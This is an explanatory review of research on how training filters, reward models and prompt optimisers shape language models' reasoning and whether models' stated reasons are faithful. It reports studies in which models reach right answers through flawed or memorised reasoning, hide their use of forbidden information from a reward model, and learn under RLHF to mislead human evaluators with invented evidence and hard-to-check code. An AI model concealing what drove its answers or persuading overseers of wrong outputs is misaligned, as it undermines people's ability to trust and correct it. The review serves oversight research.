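Format also explains much of GEPA's gain in one of two recent tests. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve prompts for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On competition mathematics, GEPA raised accuracy on new questions from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. DeepSeek's new prompt asked for only the final answer in a box and for exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had narrowly failed to match the answer key now matched it. Qwen's gain may partly reflect better mathematics, since it improved most in intermediate algebra, but the researchers did not test that subgroup separately.

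GEPA didn't improve either model on HotpotQA, and for Qwen it returned the original one-line prompt. A second optimiser, SkillOpt, made both models worse there, even though it accepted only edits that improved validation scores. For DeepSeek, it accepted one of 20 edits, a rule to include qualifying phrases in answers, because it raised the validation score by 0.8 points. The rule made answers longer and lowered the score on new questions by 6.2 points. For Qwen, SkillOpt raised the validation score by 15.6 points but lowered the score on new questions by 3.2.

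Some models may gain little from either criticism or selection. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no significant gain from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models, and six optimisation methods tied on 190 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. A prompt can correct how a model presents or organises its answer, but it can't easily supply knowledge that neither the model nor the optimiser has.

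## Reasoning kept by an answer key or a reward model

Developers can train a model on reasoning it has written instead of improving its prompt, using a filter to select which reasoning it learns from. The simplest filter is an answer key, because it checks only the final answer, but unsound reasoning can pass if it reaches the right answer by luck. Developers can instead use a reward model, trained to score responses roughly as people would, to score the whole response, including its explanation. It may give an explanation a high score because it reads well.

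### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method that uses an answer key. It starts with a large set of questions with known answers and about ten examples of worked reasoning. Guided by the examples, the model writes a rationale and an answer for each question, and the researchers keep the attempts with correct answers. In a stage they call rationalization, they give the model the correct answer to each question it got wrong and ask for a rationale that leads to that answer. They keep these rationales too if they end in the correct answer. They then train the original model on everything they kept and use the trained model for the next round.

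On commonsense questions with five options, the model GPT-J reached 60.0% when trained to give only answers. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, about the same as a model 30 times larger that gave only answers.

During rationalization, the model knows the answer before it gives reasons, like the model that praised program F. The training data omit the hint, so the model learns from these rationales as if it had found the answers unaided, which resembles HARKing. Checking the final answer is a weak test of these rationales, because the researchers had already given the model that answer. About a tenth of the final training examples came from this stage, and they improved accuracy on new questions, so reasoning written to fit a known answer can be useful for training whether or not it is sound.

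Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly. They were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to ones written by people. The researchers think this shows how hard it is to get good rationales from people, and do not conclude that the model reasoned as well as a person. The ranking measured plausibility, and some rationales behind correct answers only restated what the question asked for and asserted that the chosen option fit.

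### What an answer key lets through

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions with four options each. In 40 attempts it reasons soundly and gets the right answer. In the other 60 its reasoning is unsound, but it is right a quarter of the time by luck, which adds 15 correct answers. A filter that keeps only correct answers will keep 55 attempts, 15 of which contain unsound reasoning. This lowers the share of attempts with unsound reasoning from 60% to 27%, but a correct answer still doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound.

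If a share p of attempts is sound and always right, and unsound attempts are right with probability g, the unsound share of the kept reasoning is

(1 − p)g / (p + (1 − p)g).

With p at 40%, the result depends heavily on how unsound attempts reach the answer:

| How unsound attempts reach the answer | g | Unsound share of kept reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing between two options | 1/2 | 43% |
| Guessing among four options | 1/4 | 27% |
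| Guessing a whole number from 0 to 999 | 1/1000 | 0.15% |
| Remembering the answer | 1 | 60% |

Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions produce many poor rationales, and they call filtering these out an open problem. When they made the model's attempts more varied, it produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical model trained on multiple-choice questions, acknowledges that the model could learn to reach the right answer through illogical or factually wrong reasoning.

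Repeating the process can reduce the problem. In the four-option example, the filter changes the ratio of sound to unsound attempts from 40:60 to 40:15, a fourfold improvement. If the trained model reproduced that mixture, 73% of its next attempts would be sound, and only about 9% of the reasoning kept in the second round would be unsound. But if the model remembers the answers, g is 1 and more rounds don't improve the ratio.

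### Correct answers with flawed steps

Lucky guesses should be rare on questions that aren't multiple choice, but flawed reasoning behind correct answers is common there too. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasoning flaws of a small model that had learned mathematics from an answer key into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and correctly gets 1/4. In another, which they call miracle steps, the derivation breaks down and the correct result then appears without justification.

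Mang and colleagues suspect that the model has often memorized the result. They made it answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other flaws. Allowing 64 answers makes the test lenient, but when answers range from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model must have had some information about the answer before it wrote any reasoning, even if only its rough size.

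Estimates of how often leading models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning depend on the problems and on what counts as a flaw. Mang and colleagues gave four models 32 problems that their own small model had solved only with flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 14% of GPT-5's correct answers and 48% of o4-mini's. The researchers chose problems that tend to lead to flawed solutions, so these rates are probably higher than usual.

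*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 154 correct answers, but the solutions for 24 of these (16%) contained a false step. This count includes false claims that did not affect the answer. Such claims are difficult to find, even for careful readers. Physicists reviewed most of the solutions and language models separately reviewed all of them, and the two reviews agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79% of cases.

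Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, used a broader measure, the share of a model's correct answers that it reached through a shortcut bypassing the skill the problem was meant to test. Across eleven models, this share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

Some of these shortcuts are sound. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It took the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and found six primes that multiply to the right number. Since a whole number has only one prime factorisation, this proves the answer. The measure is therefore better evidence of whether benchmark scores reflect the intended skill than of whether the reasoning is valid.

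Ren and colleagues used a panel of language models to detect shortcuts. Measured against experts, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. They treat their figures as lower bounds because the panel missed shortcuts more often than it raised false alarms. At those error rates, however, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions contained them. It flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its false alarm rate clearly varies, and the true figures could be higher or lower than the published ones.

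*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that accepting a correct answer with flawed steps is a checker's mistake only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. The flawed steps don't matter to someone who needs only the answer, but they can badly mislead an overseer who reads them to decide whether to trust the model's next answer.

### Whether training on answers improves reasoning

Developers now commonly train models with a relative of STaR called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a typical version, the model makes a group of attempts at each question, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An attempt's "advantage" is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative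 advantage less likely.

In the four-option example, the average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Every correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about 0.9, and every wrong one about −1.1. Sound attempts are always right, so they average 0.9. Unsound attempts average

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × (−1.1) = −0.6.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning on average whenever sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to end in a correct answer. They acknowledge that this condition can fail, for example when a mistaken habit from earlier training happens to give the right result. Even when the condition holds, training reinforces a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning as strongly as one reached by sound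 reasoning.

Their experiments partly support the theory. They compared a model before and after such training, allowed each version up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and had a smaller model check the reasoning. The untrained version eventually caught up when only the answer had to be correct, but the trained version stayed ahead on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 when the reasoning also had to be correct. This advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a set with many physics questions. When Wen, Liu and colleagues repeated the training, the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning rose steadily, but many flawed solutions remained even after the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time.

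Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *FAPO*, finding flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of three models' correct attempts. When they trained one of the models with an answer key, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model goes from 20 correct answers per hundred to 60, and 30% of the correct answers have flawed reasoning at both times. The number of sound solutions has tripled, from 14 to 42, so the model reasons well more often. But when an overseer sees a correct answer, the chance that the reasoning behind it is sound is still 70%. The two studies also used different models and different judges, which could explain the rest of the disagreement.

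Improvement also varies between problems. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models and looked at hard problems that the models occasionally got right. About half of these problems never became easier. The models often reached correct answers to them through incoherent or wrong reasoning, and ensuring that training always included correct attempts did not help. One would expect this if the filter can only make sound reasoning more common when the model already produces it sometimes.

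Training can also leave a model with reasoning that it doesn't use. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting off a small model's reasoning at successive points, forcing it to answer, and measuring how much the probability of its final answer still changed. After training with an answer key, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of 40 tasks, but its influence rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence and was too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

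Yu and colleagues found two remedies: training the model on a few good worked examples first, and adding a reward for reasoning that influences the answer and that another model can follow. Adding this reward did not reduce accuracy. A higher influence score shows that the answer depends on the written reasoning, which can still be wrong.

### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Checking only the final answer against a key doesn't separate sound solutions from lucky ones, so some researchers add a judge that reads the steps. Ding and colleagues trained a small model to find flawed steps and used it to set three rewards: 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. The group's average reward is below 0 when wrong attempts outnumber sound ones, so a flawed but correct attempt has a positive advantage until sound attempts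 catch up, and a negative one after they outnumber the wrong ones. The model being trained can therefore learn from flawed successes early and drop them later. The share of flawed successes fell, and accuracy on mathematics and science questions rose above the level reached with the answer key alone.

Mang and colleagues wrote a marking scheme for each problem, had a model score whole solutions against it, and used the scores in training. They gave the trained model 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. It solved 62.6% of the problems at least once with correct reasoning, compared with 26.7% for a model trained on answers alone. Miracle steps became 71% less common.

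Both methods depend on a judge that can recognise bad reasoning, and access to the answer key can make a judge look better at this than it is. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to find errors in their physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Knowing the answer helped the judges catch 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. It did not help with flawed solutions that ended in a correct answer, where the judges caught 8 points fewer (95% interval from 20 fewer to 3 more).

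Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges false answer keys. When the key contradicted a sound solution, the judges flagged an error 58 percentage points more often, and in 83% of the additional flagged cases they placed the error in the middle of the argument. When the key matched a flawed solution's wrong answer, they flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than with the true key. The judges largely checked the conclusion against the key and then picked a step to mark as wrong. If such a judge supplied the reward, it would partly duplicate the answer key, and its written criticism would be another rationale that doesn't explain the score.

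### Explanations that hide what drove the answer

Unlike the filter in the word search, which ignored the model's reports, a reward model reads the explanation, so the model's description of its response can affect whether that response is kept. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks to see whether this encourages concealment. In one, a model answered algebra questions. The prompt included a "math book" that contained the solution and an instruction not to use the book's solutions. In the other, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession, and was told to avoid stereotypes.

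The reward model can detect whether an explanation mentions using the forbidden information, but not whether the information influenced the answer. In the algebra task, it scored correct answers highly but lowered the score if the explanation mentioned using the solutions. A response could therefore score highest by using the solution without mentioning it.

To test what the model relied on, the researchers replaced the solution with one from an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Without the solution, the untrained model's accuracy in algebra fell by 18.1 points, but its explanations had mentioned using the book only 1.6 points more often when the solution was there.

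Ferreira and colleagues first used the reward model for best-of-n. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised algebra accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Selection also improved accuracy when the solution was missing, so most of the gain was not extra cheating. The benefit of having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. The pronoun task provides clearer evidence. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the part due to the profession grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, but admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

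They then trained the model to prefer the responses that the reward model ranked highest. As a remedy, they ran each prompt a second time without the forbidden information. If the model gave the cued answer only when the information was present, they added a sentence to the response disclosing that the model had used it, and the reward model scored the longer text. The table shows how often the trained models relied on the information without disclosing it. "Majority of 16" means the model's most common answer in 16 tries.

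| Task | Before training | Ordinary reward model | Reward model with added admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, one response | 13.7% | 20.8% | 12.3% |
| Pronouns, majority of 16 | 14.1% | 25.0% | 11.7% |
| Algebra, one response | 24.8% | 27.2% | 23.6% |
| Algebra, majority of 16 | 27.2% | 33.9% | 32.5% |

The remedy worked well for pronouns but did little for algebra. The problem also depends on the reward model, since ordinary training with a smaller one did not increase concealment in the pronoun task. A simpler version of the remedy adds the admission whenever the answer changes at all, so nobody needs to know which answer the information favours. This version did not help in algebra with the reward model in the table.

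Both versions require someone to know in advance which information to remove. The researchers knew because they had planted the information. With an ordinary question, the developer would have to guess what might have influenced the answer, and would miss any influence they didn't think of.

A chat product could apply the same kind of selection to every question by running several attempts in parallel and showing the one that its reward model scores highest. The user would see only that attempt, with an explanation chosen partly for how it reads. Users told that the product "considers several answers" would still need to know whether the reward model scored the explanations along with the answers, and how many of the other attempts reached the same answer.

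### Training for human approval

Reward models usually learn from human ratings, so a model trained to score well on them may also become better at persuading people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to read and test.

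For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
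|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They were still careful, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, and its incorrect programs could still pass every test an evaluator wrote.

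When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem. The models were small and from 2023, only ten people judged the programs, and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may be different today.

A simple model shows why selecting for approval has this effect. Suppose a response's approval score is the sum of its quality and its persuasiveness, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will on average score 1.77 × √2, or 2.5, above the mean. On average, half of that lead is quality and half is persuasiveness, so the winner is better than the average response, but by only half as much as its score suggests.

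The arithmetic is the same as for the winner's curse, with persuasiveness in place of noise, but fresh data doesn't correct the error, because a persuasive response will also persuade new readers who have the same weaknesses as the first group. Detecting the error requires a check that persuasiveness can't affect as easily. Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared the evaluators' verdicts with those of several readers who had no time limit, and ran an average of 34 tests for each programming problem.

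## Asking a model why it rejected a candidate

An experiment can show whether a persuasive explanation is true if the explanation names something the experimenter can change, but showing the explanation to more readers can't. When a language model makes a choice and then explains it, the stated reason could be the real one. This wasn't possible for the paragraph about program F, because the model that wrote it had no part in the choice.

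### Supplying the missing fact

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models answer factual questions by choosing among four or six candidates, each with a short profile. The model then had to name a candidate it had ruled out and say what that candidate's profile lacked. If the profile did lack that fact, Rastogi added a sentence stating it and asked the original question again in a new conversation. The settings made the models' replies repeatable, so any change in the choice had to come from the edit.

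One question was which of two films, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from a list of six films. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall*, a silent film from 1921, was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence from another film's profile about a director who died in 2010, changed the title to *The Hole in the Wall*, and added it to that film's profile. The new sentence was false, but the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing.

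Adding any sentence might affect the choice, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football. As a further control, Rastogi added each sentence to the profile of *The Subterraneans*, which the model had not mentioned.

| Sentence added | Profile that received it | Film chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Hole in the Wall* | *The Hole in the Wall* |
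| Chilean football | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Chilean football | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

The choice changed only when the missing fact was added where the model had said it was missing. The stated reason therefore passed the test, which checks whether a reason affects the choice, not whether it is a good one. It was a poor reason, because *The Hole in the Wall* isn't one of the two films in the question and the model should have rejected it whatever its profile said. A reason can also be true even if fixing the defect it names doesn't change the choice, since the candidate may have other defects.

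The result also depended on how Rastogi measured it. When the model had to answer with a single letter, it gave *The Hole in the Wall* a probability of 5.5% before any edit, 7.9% with the missing fact and 8.9% with the football sentence.

### Mixed results

Rastogi ran the test on 1,264 cases in three designs. In each cell of the table below, the first number counts the cases in which only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, and the second counts those in which only the other edit did. Their ratio, the odds ratio, is in brackets. An asterisk marks a result that stayed significant after correction for all twelve comparisons.

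| Edits compared | Three models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | Original three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (3.57)* | 10 to 6 (1.67) | 32 to 15 (2.13) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at an unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (2.83) | 13 to 4 (3.25) | 22 to 5 (4.40)* |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 (1.89) | 15 to 18 (0.83) | 51 to 25 (2.04)* |
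| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 (2.11) | 11 to 9 (1.22) | 36 to 9 (4.00)* |

The odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26) is the best evidence that stated reasons matter, and it stayed significant whichever of the three models Rastogi left out. But the two edits led to different results in only 32 of about 380 cases, and the missing fact came out ahead by 18 cases, about 5% of the total. The other two designs did not confirm the effect, though both point in the same direction and, with so few informative cases, could easily have missed a real difference.

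If a model really prefers candidates whose profiles state a certain fact, adding that fact should also help a candidate the model never mentioned. Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect this effect. The effect was significant only with six candidates, and it disappeared when Rastogi left out one model, Mistral-7B.

The most significant result was that, with six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice far more often when it was added to the rejected candidate's profile than to an unmentioned one's. This may be because models tend to name their second choice when asked what they rejected. Before any edit, the rejected candidate had about twice the probability of the unmentioned one, so a smaller change could have put it first. There were too few cases with similar starting probabilities to test this explanation properly. Either way, someone who adds a missing fact and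 sees the choice change learns little about the stated reason unless they also try an irrelevant sentence in the same place.

The irrelevant sentences were also less natural, for example calling a film a season of Chilean football. In the third of cases where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the first design's odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. An early version of Rastogi's program for reading the models' choices mistook the rejected candidate for the chosen one in 17.1% of the replies that could be checked, and it would have produced six significant results instead of four. Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

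The repair test is much easier to interpret when a filter made the choice. Suppose the paragraph about program F had given untidy code as the reason G lost. The firm could tidy G's code without changing what it does and rerun the filter. G would still score 35 and lose, so the reason would fail the test in a single run.

### Complaints that the profile refutes

An overseer can check some reasons by reading the candidate's profile, without running an experiment. About 32% of the models' specific complaints were that the profile lacked a fact it did contain. Such a complaint is false whatever caused the choice.

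Models rarely volunteered such explanations. In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, they named a rejected candidate and its defect in 20.8% of cases without a request and in 72.5% when Rastogi asked. Asking hardly changed accuracy on the questions (68.4% without a request and 68.2% with one) or the share of specific complaints that the profile refuted. It therefore produced more explanations without making them more reliable.

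### Asking for the reason first

Rastogi asked for reasons after the choice, when they could no longer influence it. Asking first gives the reasons a chance to influence the choice, but the model may then choose differently than it would have without the request.

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this with a survey about affordable housing. Three models answered as residents with a given political party and housing situation. Each model answered the same questions in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a reason, and a reason followed by the choice. For each of the two formats with a reason, the table shows how many of the 360 choices differed from the matching choice given alone.

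| Model | Reason after the choice | Reason before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The models picked their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed even if the format had stayed the same. The middle column roughly shows how many. Allowing for this, writing the reason first had a large effect on Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one on Phi. Gemma's average support for the housing also fell by 0.36 points on a four-point scale. Phi's average hardly moved, because about as many of its answers became more supportive as became less so.

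The reasons changed too. When the reasons came before the answer, Qwen and Phi mentioned the distance to the housing over 30 percentage points more often. So someone who wants to understand a model's direct answers can't just ask it to reason first, because it may then give reasons for different answers.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that asking models for an explanation also changes how they choose between gambles. They tested 20 models on variations of three pairs of gambles. Asking for one sentence of explanation brought most models closer to always taking the gamble with the higher expected payoff, while asking for mathematical reasoning often partly reversed this shift. Models trained for reasoning generally changed less, perhaps because they already work through a problem before answering. Ge and colleagues did not separate reasons written before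 the choice from reasons written after it, so part of the effect may come from the request itself.

### People who explain choices they did not make

Psychologists have found similar problems with people's explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

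Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their decisions by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how they decided. In several experiments, observers who had only read a description of the situation named much the same causes as the people who had been in it, so the participants' explanations showed no sign of private knowledge of their own reasons.

They also acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies don't show that people can never report their reasons accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics have confused introspection about a decision with knowledge of its psychological causes. On this view, the stocking study doesn't show that people are wrong about the process of deciding. The distinction is less helpful to an overseer, who usually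 reads a rationale to find out what caused a choice.

The stocking study also doesn't show which people gave a wrong explanation, since some of them might have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to do that. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

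In 354 such trials, people noticed the swap immediately only 13% of the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers counted every later sign of detection. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited features that only the face in their hand had, which can't have been why they chose the other face. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, so their real choice still affected their explanation.

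The researchers named this effect choice blindness. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue the work of Nisbett and Wilson, which researchers had cited widely but not developed into an experimental programme.

It also affects people who rate AI responses, and reward models learn from such ratings. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two responses and then justify their choice. In 200 trials, the justification page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen, and people failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

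### Models told that they chose something else

Wu also gave 15 language models the same kind of task. After a model had chosen a response and explained its choice, Wu thanked it for preferring the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models nearly always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. Models accepted it more often when their original preference was weak.

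The models had an advantage over the people because their earlier replies were still in the conversation. To see how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu repeated the test with only the choice in the first reply. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly easier to fool. Six models stayed nearly perfect, perhaps because they read the two responses again.

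A model that explains a filter's choice has even less information. It made no choice itself earlier in the conversation, so unless it also has the scores, nothing there would contradict a false statement about which candidate won.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed models ten options and told them to choose one secretly. Every run had exactly the same text and left the model in exactly the same state, so no choice had been made at that point. When the models later had to reveal their choice, their answers were spread over the ten options, and their explanations supported whichever option had come up. In a control, the researchers put both a secret choice and a reason for it into the model's text beforehand, and the model reported that reason. A model can therefore report a reason accurately when its text contains that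 reason, which suggests that giving it the selection record could also help it explain a filter's choice.

Models also seem to have some information about their own choices beyond the visible text. In an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 had to say the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but the experimenter replaced its answer with a random word. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually said it was an accident. When the experimenter planted the word's concept in the model's internal activity before the point where the word appeared, Claude claimed the word as its own more often, and in the examples given it invented a reason for having thought of it. Planting the concept after the word did not have this effect. Claude apparently drew on its earlier internal state to judge whether it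 had chosen the word, but its explanation for choosing it was false.

Whether the request attributes the choice to the model may also matter. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models are less likely to change an earlier answer when they can see that they gave it. When the researchers attributed the earlier answer to another model, the models changed it about a third of the time whether or not they could see it. A model asked to explain "your choice" might therefore defend a filter's output more strongly than one asked about "the system's choice", but the experiment did not test explanations.

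A convincing explanation of a mistake isn't a sign of good judgement either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to match texts to their authors' ages, then told them the correct answers and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged texts in separate sessions. Six models are too few to establish a general relationship, and the model had no chance to learn from one session to the next. Still, an overseer who judged the models by their explanations could easily have trusted the least accurate one.

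### How far explanations help prediction

The main evidence on the other side is Mayne and colleagues' finding that models' explanations of their own answers help observers predict what the models will do next. Depending on the topic, the explanations removed between 6% of prediction errors (for moral dilemmas) and 43% (for diabetes). Even perfect explanations would have left some errors, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations removed 35.6% of the errors, while knowing the model's most likely answer to every question would have removed 77.8%.

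Mayne and colleagues compared models' own explanations with those from other models, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with those of outside observers, but the result was different. A model's own explanations were slightly more useful than those from models in other families, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This knowledge could come from the hidden reasoning that many models write before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which write none, also had an advantage, of 1.7 percentage points.

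A model from another family may be too different to explain the choice as well as the model that made it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) uses a stricter test, checking whether a model's statements about language predict its own internal probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. The models failed this test. This result casts doubt on Mayne and colleagues' explanation for the small advantage they measured, but it doesn't contradict the advantage itself, because the task was different from explaining a decision.

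When a filter makes the choice, the model that writes the rationale did not choose, so the other models' explanations are more relevant. Those explanations were nearly as useful as models' explanations of themselves, but they all came from models that had given the same answer as the model they were explaining. A model that explains a filter's choice normally learns the result first, and might have picked a different candidate.

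The benefit could also apply when the filter is a language model that reads the candidates, as in Agent Laboratory. A developer can check this by asking the explaining model to pick a candidate before telling it which one the filter chose. If the two usually match, the model's reasons may help an overseer predict the filter's later choices. Otherwise, the results of Mayne and colleagues give no grounds for relying on its explanations.

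When the filter only compares scores, the explaining model may be able to predict roughly which programs will score well, but it needs the scores to explain why program F beat program G.
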